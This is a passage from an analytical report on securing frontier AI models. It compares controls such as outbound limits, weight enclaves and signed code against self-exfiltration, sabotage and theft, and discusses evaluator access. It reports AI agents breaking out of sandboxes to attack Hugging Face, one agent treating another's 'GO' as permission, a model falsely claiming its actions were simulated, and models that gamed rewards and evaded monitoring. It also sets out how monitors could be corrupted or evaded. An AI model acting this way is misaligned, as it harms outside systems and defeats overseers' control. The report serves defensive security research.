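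Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its monitoring had largely missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August. The company later scanned 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity.

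The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model took a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet.

Little is publicly known about how often models inside AI companies leave their assigned environment. US Congressman Casar (2026) complained in a September 2 letter that Anthropic had not answered this question or told him which of its internal systems a compromised model could reach. Outsiders would need to know which systems are reachable to judge the risk of self-exfiltration.

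### What each control does

Companies designed most of the controls in the earlier sections to counter human attackers. The table shows estimates of how much each control helps against the dangers described in this section.

| Control | Model copies its weights out | Model misuses computers or sabotages research | Outsider corrupts the model or its monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbound limit | Strong: slows any sender equally | Almost none: little data has to leave | None: the attack comes in |
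| Weight enclave | Strong: separates the model's code from its weights | Partial: blocks attacks on outside systems, but research continues on the network around the enclave | Partial: leaves fewer ways in |
| Signed code | Strong inside the enclave | Partial: depends on how well reviewers spot hidden flaws | Strong for software, none for training data |
| Two-person authorization | Partial: one stolen login is not enough | Weak: covers only listed actions | Partial: covers changes to the monitor if the company lists them |
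| Staff vetting | Weak: removes human helpers | Almost none | Partial: removes some infiltrators |
| Data screening | Weak: may stop harmful instructions from outside | Weak: misses what models write to one another | Most direct, but unreliable |

An outbound limit is the best defence against self-exfiltration because it works regardless of who is sending the data or how skilled they are. Running a thousand copies of the model does not get around it, since the copies share the same connection. But the limit would hardly have slowed the attack on Hugging Face, because commands are short. Even if each of the 70,000 items on the agents' message board had been a full page of text, the total would have been 210 megabytes, which a connection capped at 100 kilobytes a second could carry in 35 minutes.

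In the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, a weight enclave keeps model-written code away from the weights by running it on the surrounding network. That network has no internet connection, which would probably have protected Hugging Face. But the research also takes place there, so a misaligned model could spoil an experiment without accessing the enclave.

The enclave runs only signed code, and Thiergart and colleagues forbid interactive coding there, so a model can't write a program that reads the weights file and run it on the spot. An outsider can't quietly replace the monitoring software either. However, a signature only shows that someone approved the code. Claude writes more than 80 percent of Anthropic's internal code, according to figures cited by Transformer, so a model could hide a flaw in a program that people later sign.

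Suppose a model planted 50 flaws and reviewers had a 95 percent chance of catching each one. The chance that at least one got through would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. Reviewers would also catch 47 or 48 of them on average, which should reveal that the model was planting them, unless the flaws looked like ordinary mistakes.

Two-person authorization stops a model that has obtained one employee's login from using it to export the weights, but the second approver has to be independent. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on the company's systems. OpenAI recounts that another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, and the first treated this as permission. Copies of a model share the same training and probably the same faults, so having one approve another's requests might add very little protection. Two-person authorization also covers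 only the actions a company has listed, though the list could include large computing jobs and changes to monitoring systems.

Staff vetting hardly applies to a model, which has no criminal record, debts or foreign contacts. Vetting staff may still keep out people who would help a misaligned model or corrupt a well-behaved one. The closest equivalent for the model itself is testing before release, which did not predict what Mythos 5 would do.

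Data screening is the most direct defence against an outsider who wants to corrupt a model through its training data. The draft applies it to data from outside the company, so it misses much of what a misaligned model might do. The agents' messages and the notes in the Reuters report came from inside. Such text could influence other agents or end up in a later model's training data without passing through the screening area.

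### How far the defences overlap

Thiergart and colleagues write that measures against misaligned or compromised models "substantially overlap" with those against states. The first version of their standard relies on this overlap, since it contains no measures specific to misaligned models.

The claim holds up well for self-exfiltration, because the outbound limit, the enclave and signed code work the same way whether the thief is a person or a model. In recent work, Anthropic lists its own models "hacking out" as a risk alongside ordinary weight theft. It has reduced the number of accounts with standing access to the weights and blocked all outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and both measures help against either risk. An outsider who corrupts a model may well be working for a state, so defences against states almost by definition apply to that threat too, although data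 screening is not yet reliable.

The claim is much weaker for a model that stays inside the company and misuses its position. Security against spies works largely by keeping people and programs away from the things they could damage. But the draft is mainly meant for companies close to automating their research, which want their models to design the experiments and write the code. They can't lock a model out of the research and still use it for that work.

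OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack is a useful test of the claim, because the company had to decide how to prevent a repeat. Its plan has four parts. Security and containment, which includes stricter isolation and fewer connections, consists of standard defences against a state. Monitoring and incident response overlap with those defences only partly. Watching the network for unusual traffic helps against any intruder, but OpenAI is also expanding its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out before they act, which can't be done with a human spy. Alignment training, the fourth part, has no equivalent in defence against states.

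The measures specific to models may also be among the most effective. OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later test, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI ran them with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. A change of instructions would not make a human spy that much less dangerous. Both figures are preliminary and come from OpenAI itself, and the estimate for the monitor benefits from hindsight.

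Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the partner had isolated the test environments as intended. That is surely true, and it supports strict isolation. But OpenAI's agents broke out of sandboxes that had no direct internet access. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents improve. So a company that met the first version of the SL5 standard would have good protection against self-exfiltration, but would still need a separate plan for a model that does damage from inside the company.

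### Is sabotage easier than theft?

Some people go further and argue that sabotage is a bigger danger than theft, because it is easier and would be enough to cause a catastrophe. They reason that a company can't limit the data entering a protected network nearly as tightly as the data leaving it, because training a model takes enormous amounts of outside data.

To steal a model with 1 trillion weights, a thief has to get roughly 2 terabytes out past a strict limit. Training that model under the Chinchilla rule takes roughly 20 trillion tokens, or 90 terabytes of incoming text. A saboteur who controlled only a millionth of that text would have about 90 megabytes to work with, or 30,000 pages.

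The saboteur's next step depends on whether the model is already misaligned. If it is, and the company relies on a second model to monitor it, the saboteur only has to corrupt the monitor, for example through its training data. The misaligned model then causes the damage itself. If the model is well aligned, the company may have put fewer controls around it, and the saboteur could try to undo the alignment of a single running copy. This looks easier than stealing the weights, since people often use simple tricks to get models to ignore their safety training.

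Anthropic has some evidence that bad training material can do this kind of damage. It deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) that models could cheat on. The model broke out of simulated sandboxes, attacked simulated companies and tried to get around safety monitoring. Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. An outside saboteur would have a harder job, however, because his material would have to get past review and would then be mixed with a lot of sound training data.

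That review misses some problems. When Anthropic froze its training environments for about a month in the spring, it flagged more than 10 percent of them for problems such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating. People had dismissed some correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms. A review that misses accidental flaws would probably miss some deliberate ones too.

An obvious objection is that few attackers would want a catastrophe. A state can use a model it steals, but if it turns a rival's model loose, it may become one of the victims. States do have a reason to slow a rival's research, and Thiergart and colleagues expect them to try, but a saboteur with that aim would prefer damage that stays inside the rival's company.

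Success is also harder to confirm in sabotage than in theft. Someone who has stolen a model can run it and see whether it works. A saboteur usually can't tell whether the corrupted data survived filtering and later training, or whether a second monitor is still working. Anthropic tested several monitors on the records of its three main incidents, and they did not all fail together. A new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. The classifiers that screen for hacking in one of Anthropic's released models would have blocked all three incidents. A saboteur would therefore have to defeat several different monitors, unless the company trained them all on the same corrupted data.

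Finally, a company can often undo sabotage, unlike theft, by returning to a version of the model saved before the damage. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after noticing that the model had started to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier version.

These objections weaken the claim that sabotage is enough to cause a catastrophe, but a company may still be unsafe even if nobody can steal its weights. Going back to an earlier version works only if someone notices the problem in time and the saved versions and logs are intact. A company that requires two people to approve an export of the weights therefore has good reason to require the same for changes to its monitors, training environments and backups.

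## What strict security costs alignment research and outside evaluation

To catch a misaligned model before it does damage, a company has to let people study it closely, but strict security limits who can do this and how. Giving outside evaluators access also weakens security, because an attacker could bribe or hack any of them.

### Why alignment research needs so much access

Nobody has a theory that reliably predicts how a new model will behave, so most alignment research consists of experiments on models. Researchers change the training and watch what happens, or attack their own monitoring systems to find the gaps. They learn the most from the newest model, since a weaker one may not have the same faults or the skill to hide them. For example, Anthropic's experiment with 80 flawed training environments required training a powerful model to cheat and then letting it attack simulated companies.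 Interpretability researchers need even deeper access, because they study the weights or the numbers that the model calculates from them.

Some alignment researchers who support strict security expect it to slow their field a great deal, possibly more than it slows research on capabilities. They expect these costs:

- Researchers wait for permission to run an experiment or use a tool, and for someone to unlock their workspace after a false alarm.
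- The company forbids some experiments altogether.
- Data from an experiment can't leave if it might reveal too much about the weights.
- Researchers can't freely use the newest model as an assistant, because nobody knows yet whether to trust it.
- They may discuss their ideas with fewer colleagues, and they see fewer results from other teams.
- Constant interruptions make the work less enjoyable.

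These researchers still think that a company building something so dangerous should accept these drawbacks. But the items on the list are predictions, and the researchers give no measured delay for any of them.

The loss of colleagues and results comes mainly from rules that protect know-how. A company could avoid much of this loss by protecting its weights strictly and its know-how less strictly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues allow for this by using separate scales for the two.

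Losing the newest model as an assistant could become the biggest setback that strict security causes for alignment research. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes a METR report from November 2026 on how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. The report estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work on research probably accounts for most of the acceleration. Alignment research may gain less from AI assistance, but a team without it could still fall far behind the people who build the models.

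### One experiment inside an enclave

Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a new model can tell that it is giving a false answer. She plans to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations, which are the numbers it calculates while it writes. In an ordinary company she could load the model in an interactive coding window, look at some activations, and change her program every few minutes. Under the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, the model is in a weight enclave and the experiment would go roughly like this:

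1. She writes her program outside the enclave and tries it on a less dangerous model.
2. The company tests the program, with state attackers in mind, and signs it. The signature would mean little if she could sign her own code, so she probably has to wait for someone else.
3. The signed program runs inside the enclave, where it collects the activations and trains the probe.
4. The program reduces the results to a summary and sends it out through the capped connection.

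The cap decides what she gets to see. If the model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers of 2 bytes for every token, the activations take up

100 × 10,000 × 2 bytes = 2 megabytes per token.

For 10,000 answers of 500 tokens each, that comes to 10 terabytes, five times the size of a 2-terabyte model. At 100 kilobytes a second, they would take more than three years to leave the enclave. A finished probe for one layer is about 10,000 numbers, or 20 kilobytes, and would leave in a fifth of a second. A table showing how often the probe was right is even smaller.

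The enclave therefore suits a researcher who knows in advance what she wants to measure, but it is much worse for exploration. Thiergart and colleagues forbid interactive coding inside, so if she notices something odd in the activations, she can't follow it up immediately. She also can't send the raw activations to a colleague at a university. If, for illustration, each new version of the program needs a day of testing and signing, 50 attempts that would otherwise take an afternoon take ten working weeks. A company with a fast review team might do much better.

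A company could shorten the wait by approving one general tool and letting researchers send it settings instead of new code. This would probably work well for routine measurements, but a tool that can set any internal value and read any result would again allow the column-by-column theft that Thiergart and colleagues want to prevent. The company can restrict what the tool accepts and reveals, but each restriction rules out some questions researchers might ask.

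Monitoring research has a similar problem. To save bandwidth, the draft suggests stripping out a model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, but many monitors read that reasoning. Those monitors would have to run inside the enclave, where every new version needs testing and a signature. A person could still review the most suspicious cases outside, since 10,000 tokens of reasoning take up about 45 kilobytes and could be sent out in half a second.

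### How testing helps attackers

Evaluators often need a model without its safeguards, because a filter that blocks hacking requests also hides how well the model can hack. Anthropic therefore gives cybersecurity evaluators, and some early customers, models with reduced safeguards. They reach the model over a network with an API key, which works like a password. A thief who stole the key could use the model without copying its weights. Unlike stolen weights, the key stops working once the company notices the theft and cancels it.

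The tests can also go wrong when nobody is trying to steal the weights. Anthropic explains that hacking tests favour models that are persistent and good at getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run these tests many thousands of times. Before the 2026 incidents, the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, which was configuring the test environment correctly. Developers also share testing firms, so one firm's mistakes can affect several developers at once. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, the Israeli start-up Irregular was the outside tester in incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

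Anthropic has since asked every organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to stricter rules. The sandbox has no internet access by default, and the evaluator checks this before each evaluation and keeps the API key outside the sandbox. Before the test, the model tries to break out under close supervision, ideally with a second sandbox around the first. The evaluator confirms that the tasks can be solved, because agents that can't solve a task often look for another way. The evaluator must also tell the model not to use the internet, rather than tell it that there is no access. A monitor watches the run and ends it if the model goes outside its limits. All this takes engineers and time, which a small non-profit can spare less easily than a large company.

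Stored transcripts create a different risk. Anthropic could search 481 million of them for further incidents only because it had kept them. Even at 1,000 tokens each, they would contain about 2 terabytes of text, as much data as the weights of a large model. A rival could train a similar model on that text, and records of hacking tests may contain working attacks. If a company deleted its transcripts quickly, a thief could steal less, but the company would be unable to investigate an incident it discovered months later. Keeping them in a separate, closely guarded archive seems better, provided that the people and models investigating incidents have access.

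### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman then promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Six days later, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) named the first of these "embedded" evaluators, Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Embedded evaluators are supposed to follow models through training, talk to employees, and check that the company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic acknowledged in the announcement that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it.

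Anthropic pays Accenture directly but would like pooled or government funding in the long term. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that more than 100 researchers published a letter the same day asking for evaluators that have no other significant business with AI companies.

Security soon became part of the negotiations. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The parties discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Barring them would also make it harder to compare the companies' safety practices from the inside. Reuters' sources said both companies still wanted strict control over what evaluators published as late as October 5. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions,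 and OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports.

The resulting agreements differ a great deal. Anthropic's most open one is with METR, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported on October 15. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes it as the highest of three levels of access. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

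OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on November 16. Apollo Research, which will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, has the most detailed terms. Zvi quotes many of these terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with company laptops and office space | Six people for four months |
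| Systems | Internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Conversations | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others |
| Publication | No prior approval | Two reports, which can use what staff said only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
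| What the company may hold back | Customer data, legally privileged material, certain details of model architecture | Confidential information, including for reasons of security or intellectual property |

The other three evaluators at OpenAI have narrower tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire will send interpretability researchers to examine models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's staff.

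Zvi welcomes the agreements but argues they fall well short of Altman's promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objects that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen these relationships.

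Protecting the weights does not seem to require terms as narrow as OpenAI's. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, evaluators may get access to "checkpoints", which are versions of a model saved during training. But METR's work involves sampling from these checkpoints, which means sending prompts and reading the answers, and this does not require a copy of the file. If 1,000 employees can already use the same systems, six evaluators increase the number of people an attacker could target by only 0.6 percent. Company laptops also keep the work on machines the company controls. Anthropic, which also has valuable weights, was willing to give METR much broader access.

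The know-how is harder to protect from evaluators, because they can remember what they learn. Even under its agreement with METR, Anthropic withholds some architectural details. Reuters reports that such secrets can overlap with information an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which can lead to arguments and redactions.

Too little time can also weaken an evaluation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says the three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack first got two days at OpenAI's offices, then later visits that brought the total to six. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Four months should allow Apollo to do more of the reading itself.

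### Whistleblowers and the public

A security team looking for spies will notice an employee who contacts an outsider and uses disappearing messages. A whistleblower may do the same, and can be hard to tell apart from a spy.

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Security officers examined their personal phones and found that some of the researchers had set their chats with this person to disappear.

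OpenAI and the researchers disagree about why they were fired. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that the company had objected to his use of "unsanctioned channels" with a third party. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that he has also said talking to METR was part of his job. Outsiders can't determine who is right because the relevant details are confidential.

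The dispute also shows how a trade secret can be a safety problem. The three researchers had warned colleagues about possible new model designs that could improve capabilities but make models harder to understand or control. People outside the company can't assess such a warning without knowing something about the design. The researchers fear that their dismissal will discourage others from speaking openly. This is plausible even if OpenAI is right about what they did, because employees who are unsure what they may say will probably say less than the rules allow.

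Embedded evaluators could help here, because employees could tell them about a problem without breaking the rules. METR's agreement with Anthropic comes close to allowing this, but it excludes subjects such as model architecture. Apollo's terms are less suitable for someone with a complaint about OpenAI. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, the evaluators have to involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and can request official statements about what they have learned informally, according to the report on Boise State Public Radio's website. That may work for a technical question, but a frightened employee is unlikely to want the company to know that he asked to talk.

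The public has to rely on what the evaluators can publish. In its November report on Anthropic, METR disclosed that some of the findings that most influenced its conclusions about risk were redacted. Zvi notes that the missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, which might have shown whether AI research is likely to keep accelerating. Readers therefore can't fully check METR's reasoning. METR is allowed to describe what Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees, so readers at least know that something is missing.

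### Engineers and time

Security work also takes staff away from other work. In early April 2026, several months before it discovered that its models had broken into real systems, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. If all 150 engineers stayed for two and a half months, the effort took about 31 person-years (150 × 2.5 / 12).

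Anthropic's account of its security effort is the best public evidence of what a frontier developer gives up for stronger security, but it contains little about the effect on alignment research. Most of the known sacrifices were in product work. Researchers also moved, but they came from pretraining and reinforcement learning and went to work on safeguards as well as security, so work against misuse and misalignment may have gained people. Anthropic says the effort took priority over research where necessary, but doesn't specify which research or how much.

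The pauses after the July disclosures affected safety work more directly. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, and briefly its own as well, so it learned less about how dangerous those models were. It had resumed both by the end of August under the new rules.

Anthropic also paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks while it built a monitor for them. If a model loses reward whenever the monitor catches it breaking out, it may learn to break out in ways that the monitor misses, so Anthropic modified the monitor to avoid encouraging this. Most training had resumed by the end of August, though some environments were still waiting for a manual review or a newer version of the monitor.

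Some of this time went into work that improved both security and alignment. The month-long freeze in the spring, for instance, let Anthropic repair environments that rewarded cheating. It would therefore be misleading to attribute the whole delay to security.

### Can the cost come down?

The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, agrees that security slows research. If fewer people can work with a model, fewer can improve it, and sealing off information means fewer people think about each problem. He adds that a company could not accept a measure that slowed it by, say, 50 percent, because its closest competitors are only months behind. He thinks most single measures would slow it much less, but introducing all of them at once would be very disruptive.

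He responds to people who think strong security is not worth the cost by arguing that companies don't have to develop it alone. A company that invents a better defence captures only part of the benefit, so governments and philanthropists have reason to pay for some of the research. Trials would show how quickly the costs fall with experience. Some security tools also save time. Single sign-on, which lets employees log in once for many services, is safer and more convenient than a separate password for each.

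Brundage particularly wants open, well-documented designs for interfaces that let employees use and fine-tune a model but not copy it. Several companies could adapt the same design. He points out that almost all uses of a model, even by a developer's own researchers, don't require direct access to the weights. Companies could also reserve the strictest rules for the few models that need them.

This is convincing for much of alignment research. Testing how a model behaves, or trying to get past its monitor, mostly requires sending prompts and reading answers, which a good interface can allow. Fine-tuning also covers many of the training experiments. Interpretability research benefits least, because it studies the weights and activations that such an interface hides. Interpretability researchers would need their own shared tools, which companies could test and approve once for use inside an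 enclave.

Brundage also suspects that protecting a large share of the know-how would cost too much. Companies that accepted this and focused on protecting the weights could let evaluators see more and employees speak more freely. The recent agreements suggest companies are reluctant to do this, at least for model architectures.

An experiment could test some of these arguments with measurements, and the prototype SL5 data centres that Thiergart's team is building would be a good place to run it. Two groups of researchers could attempt the same interpretability project, one inside a mock enclave and one with ordinary access, and record how long they waited for approvals and which experiments they gave up.

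## Whether weight security buys time for alignment work

Strict security slows alignment research, but it may also give that research more time. A developer that finds a fault in its newest model has time to stop and fix it only while no rival is about to build a similar model and use it without the fix. If a rival steals the weights, the developer loses that time, and most of the controls it had put around the model don't apply to the stolen copy.

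### What a theft does to misalignment measures

A stolen copy runs without the developer's monitors, sandboxes, and misuse filters. The thief can build replacements but lacks the developer's records of past failures, which show what a monitor should look for.

The developer also can't correct a stolen copy. Suppose a thief copies a model in January, and in March the developer discovers that the model hides its own mistakes. The developer can retrain its own version, while the thief goes on using the faulty one. If the developer knows about the theft, it could publish a warning, though the thief might think it was a trick.

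Further training can also remove what the developer trained into the model, and people already do this to open-weight models, whose weights are public. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes "abliteration", a way of removing a model's safety constraints, and quotes cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos, who calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless".

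Cappos was talking about safeguards against misuse. A thief has less reason to remove a model's honesty or obedience, because he wants those qualities too. He could still damage them by accident. Training to repair compressed weights might cause such damage, and the tests by Brown and colleagues would not have revealed it. Training the copy for new tasks could do more harm. When Anthropic trained a model on tasks that rewarded cheating, the model also attacked simulated companies.

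The danger from a stolen model depends on who has the copy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that publishing the weights of a dangerous model creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". A state that stole a model would probably keep it private, which would be less dangerous than a public leak, at least until someone else stole the state's copy.

### The argument from time

Fixing a misaligned model can take months, and a company that stops to do it lets its competitors catch up. If those competitors are less careful, they may just build the dangerous model first. A company with a long lead can stop without that risk, and Anthropic now makes its willingness to pause depend on having such a lead. Theft shrinks the lead to roughly the time the thief needs to get the copy running, because the thief gets the company's best model without building it.

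In a hypothetical case, a company leads its closest rival by six months. After finding signs that its newest model deceives its testers, the company plans to pause development for four months, while the rival continues at its usual pace. If the rival steals the weights just before the pause, the lead falls to one month.

| | No theft | Theft just before the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Lead when the pause begins | 6 months | 1 month |
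| Lead after one month | 5 months | None |
| Lead after four months | 2 months | None: the rival is 3 months ahead |

After the theft, the company has to either give up three quarters of the planned work or let the rival overtake it. A later theft does less damage. A theft three months into the pause would cut the lead from three months to one, and the two companies would be level when the pause ends. But a long pause also gives the thief more time to try.

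The company also has to notice the theft. Otherwise it will finish the pause believing it is two months ahead when it is three months behind. Brundage points out in *Why Security Comes First* that a company with lax security may never find out that someone has stolen its technology.

Suppose the chance of a theft before the pause is 60 percent with weak security and 20 percent with strong security. Strong security then raises the company's chance of finishing its four-month pause still ahead from 40 to 80 percent. This gain disappears if another competitor, which would never steal anything, is only two months behind, because the company would lose its lead halfway through the pause however well it guarded its weights. Security can therefore protect a pause only if the company is far enough ahead of all its rivals, or if the closest ones agree to pause too.

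### How far behind the rivals are

Companies reveal little about their unreleased models, so the best public evidence comes from comparing released ones. Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so this lag also gives a rough idea of the American lead over China.

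Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index of capability. On that index, the gap in early 2026 was about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects newer results on narrower skills, including a test of reasoning about photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

*How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, divides each of 17 benchmarks into score thresholds. For every threshold, it counts the months between the first closed model to pass and the first open-weight model to do so. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed the same ones in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

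Two government bodies have also measured the lag. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested a DeepSeek model, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports on AISI's analysis of models' hacking ability.

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General index | 3 months |
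| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index | 4 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall | About 8 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Benchmarks with public questions | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Benchmarks with private questions | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, in The Decoder | Hacking | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
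| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The longer lags on private benchmarks suggest that some developers of open models train on public test questions, or at least tailor their training to the tests. *How far behind are open models* predicts that the lag on real work is longer still. However, testers often run open models through outside providers to keep private questions secret, and a provider's faulty setup could make the models look worse than they are.

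A six-month lead is therefore realistic, but a four-month pause would use up most of it, or all of the lead as measured by Epoch AI's general index. The lead could be longer if a company has a better model that it uses only internally. It could also be much shorter, because another American company may be closer behind than any developer of open models.

It isn't clear whether open models are falling further behind. *How far behind are open models* finds that the lag has grown since January 2025, while AISI found that it had shrunk for hacking. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that open models will stay in "perpetual catch-up", but close behind in coding, where public code and automatic checking make training easier. The small lag in coding matters because coding is a large part of AI research.

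Cyber defenders, like alignment researchers, can use the time. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. That time may be short. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

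### Distillation

A rival can shorten the lead without stealing the weights. In distillation, it sends questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. China rejects such accusations, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

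Distillation needs little data. Epoch AI estimates the amount for DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 billion tokens, or about 18 gigabytes of text. At 100 kilobytes a second, that would take two days to transfer out, compared with 231 days for a 2-terabyte model. MiniMax may have collected as many as 100 billion tokens from Claude, or roughly 450 gigabytes. All of it would have left as ordinary answers to customers, so neither a limit on outbound data nor a check for hidden data would have stopped it.

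Distillation produces a weaker model than theft would. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models, the version with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent on a mathematics competition and the version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent, while R1 itself scored 79.8 percent. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than on other work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Moonshot's Kimi K3 significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason.

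Epoch AI estimates, on evidence it calls patchy, that distillation lets a company reach similar general ability with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. The savings are limited partly because models learn much of their reasoning through trial and error in reinforcement learning, which training on another model's answers can't fully replace.

Companies try to detect distillation. Tom's Hardware describes prompts that told Claude it was in a debugging session and should repeat its private reasoning word for word. Anthropic banned the accounts and blocked the internet addresses of some organisations. Its models also now summarise their reasoning, which makes the output less useful for training. But a rival can buy chat logs from services whose customers used the model legitimately, or get access through grey-market resellers that bypass regional blocks.

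A developer can prevent nearly all of this by using the model only internally. It would probably do so during a pause over misalignment, since it would not want to sell a model that deceives its testers. Rivals could then distill only its older models, and stealing the weights would be their main shortcut to the new one. So weight security protects more of a company's lead when its best model stays internal, as the draft SL5 standard assumes.

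### Leaked know-how

Keeping a model internal does not protect the methods used to build it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts for their July 2026 study of these "algorithmic insights". They list 44 attack vectors, six of which are not in RAND's study of weights. The additions include former employees, people who draw secrets out in conversation, and someone reading a screen over a researcher's shoulder.

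The experts ranked spying through people as the most serious threat. Even an amateur has a good chance of succeeding with some methods, such as using exposed passwords or misconfigured systems, because these depend more on the company's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

A company can put most of its weights on guarded servers, but its researchers have to know the methods they work with. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore build their five levels around compartments, which limit how much any one person or system knows. They assume that the company also secures its weights, and add measures such as these:

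| Level | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Intrusion detection and monitoring of important computers |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it; exit procedures for departing staff |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments and document labels; monitoring for unusual staff behaviour; no personal devices for AI research |
| ISL4 | Encryption between compartments; strict travel rules; review of staff publications; planted false information that helps to trace leaks |
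| ISL5 | Isolated sites; no remote work on protected methods; nobody in more than one top compartment; living quarters on site |

Stolen know-how takes longer to use than stolen weights, because the thief still needs computers, data and skilled engineers to train a model. But the know-how can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite figures that allow a rough estimate of how much time a leak could save. Better methods have reduced the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year, while the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold. Together that is a fifteenfold gain in effective computing power each year. A saving of *g* times is then worth about

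12 × log *g* / log 15 months

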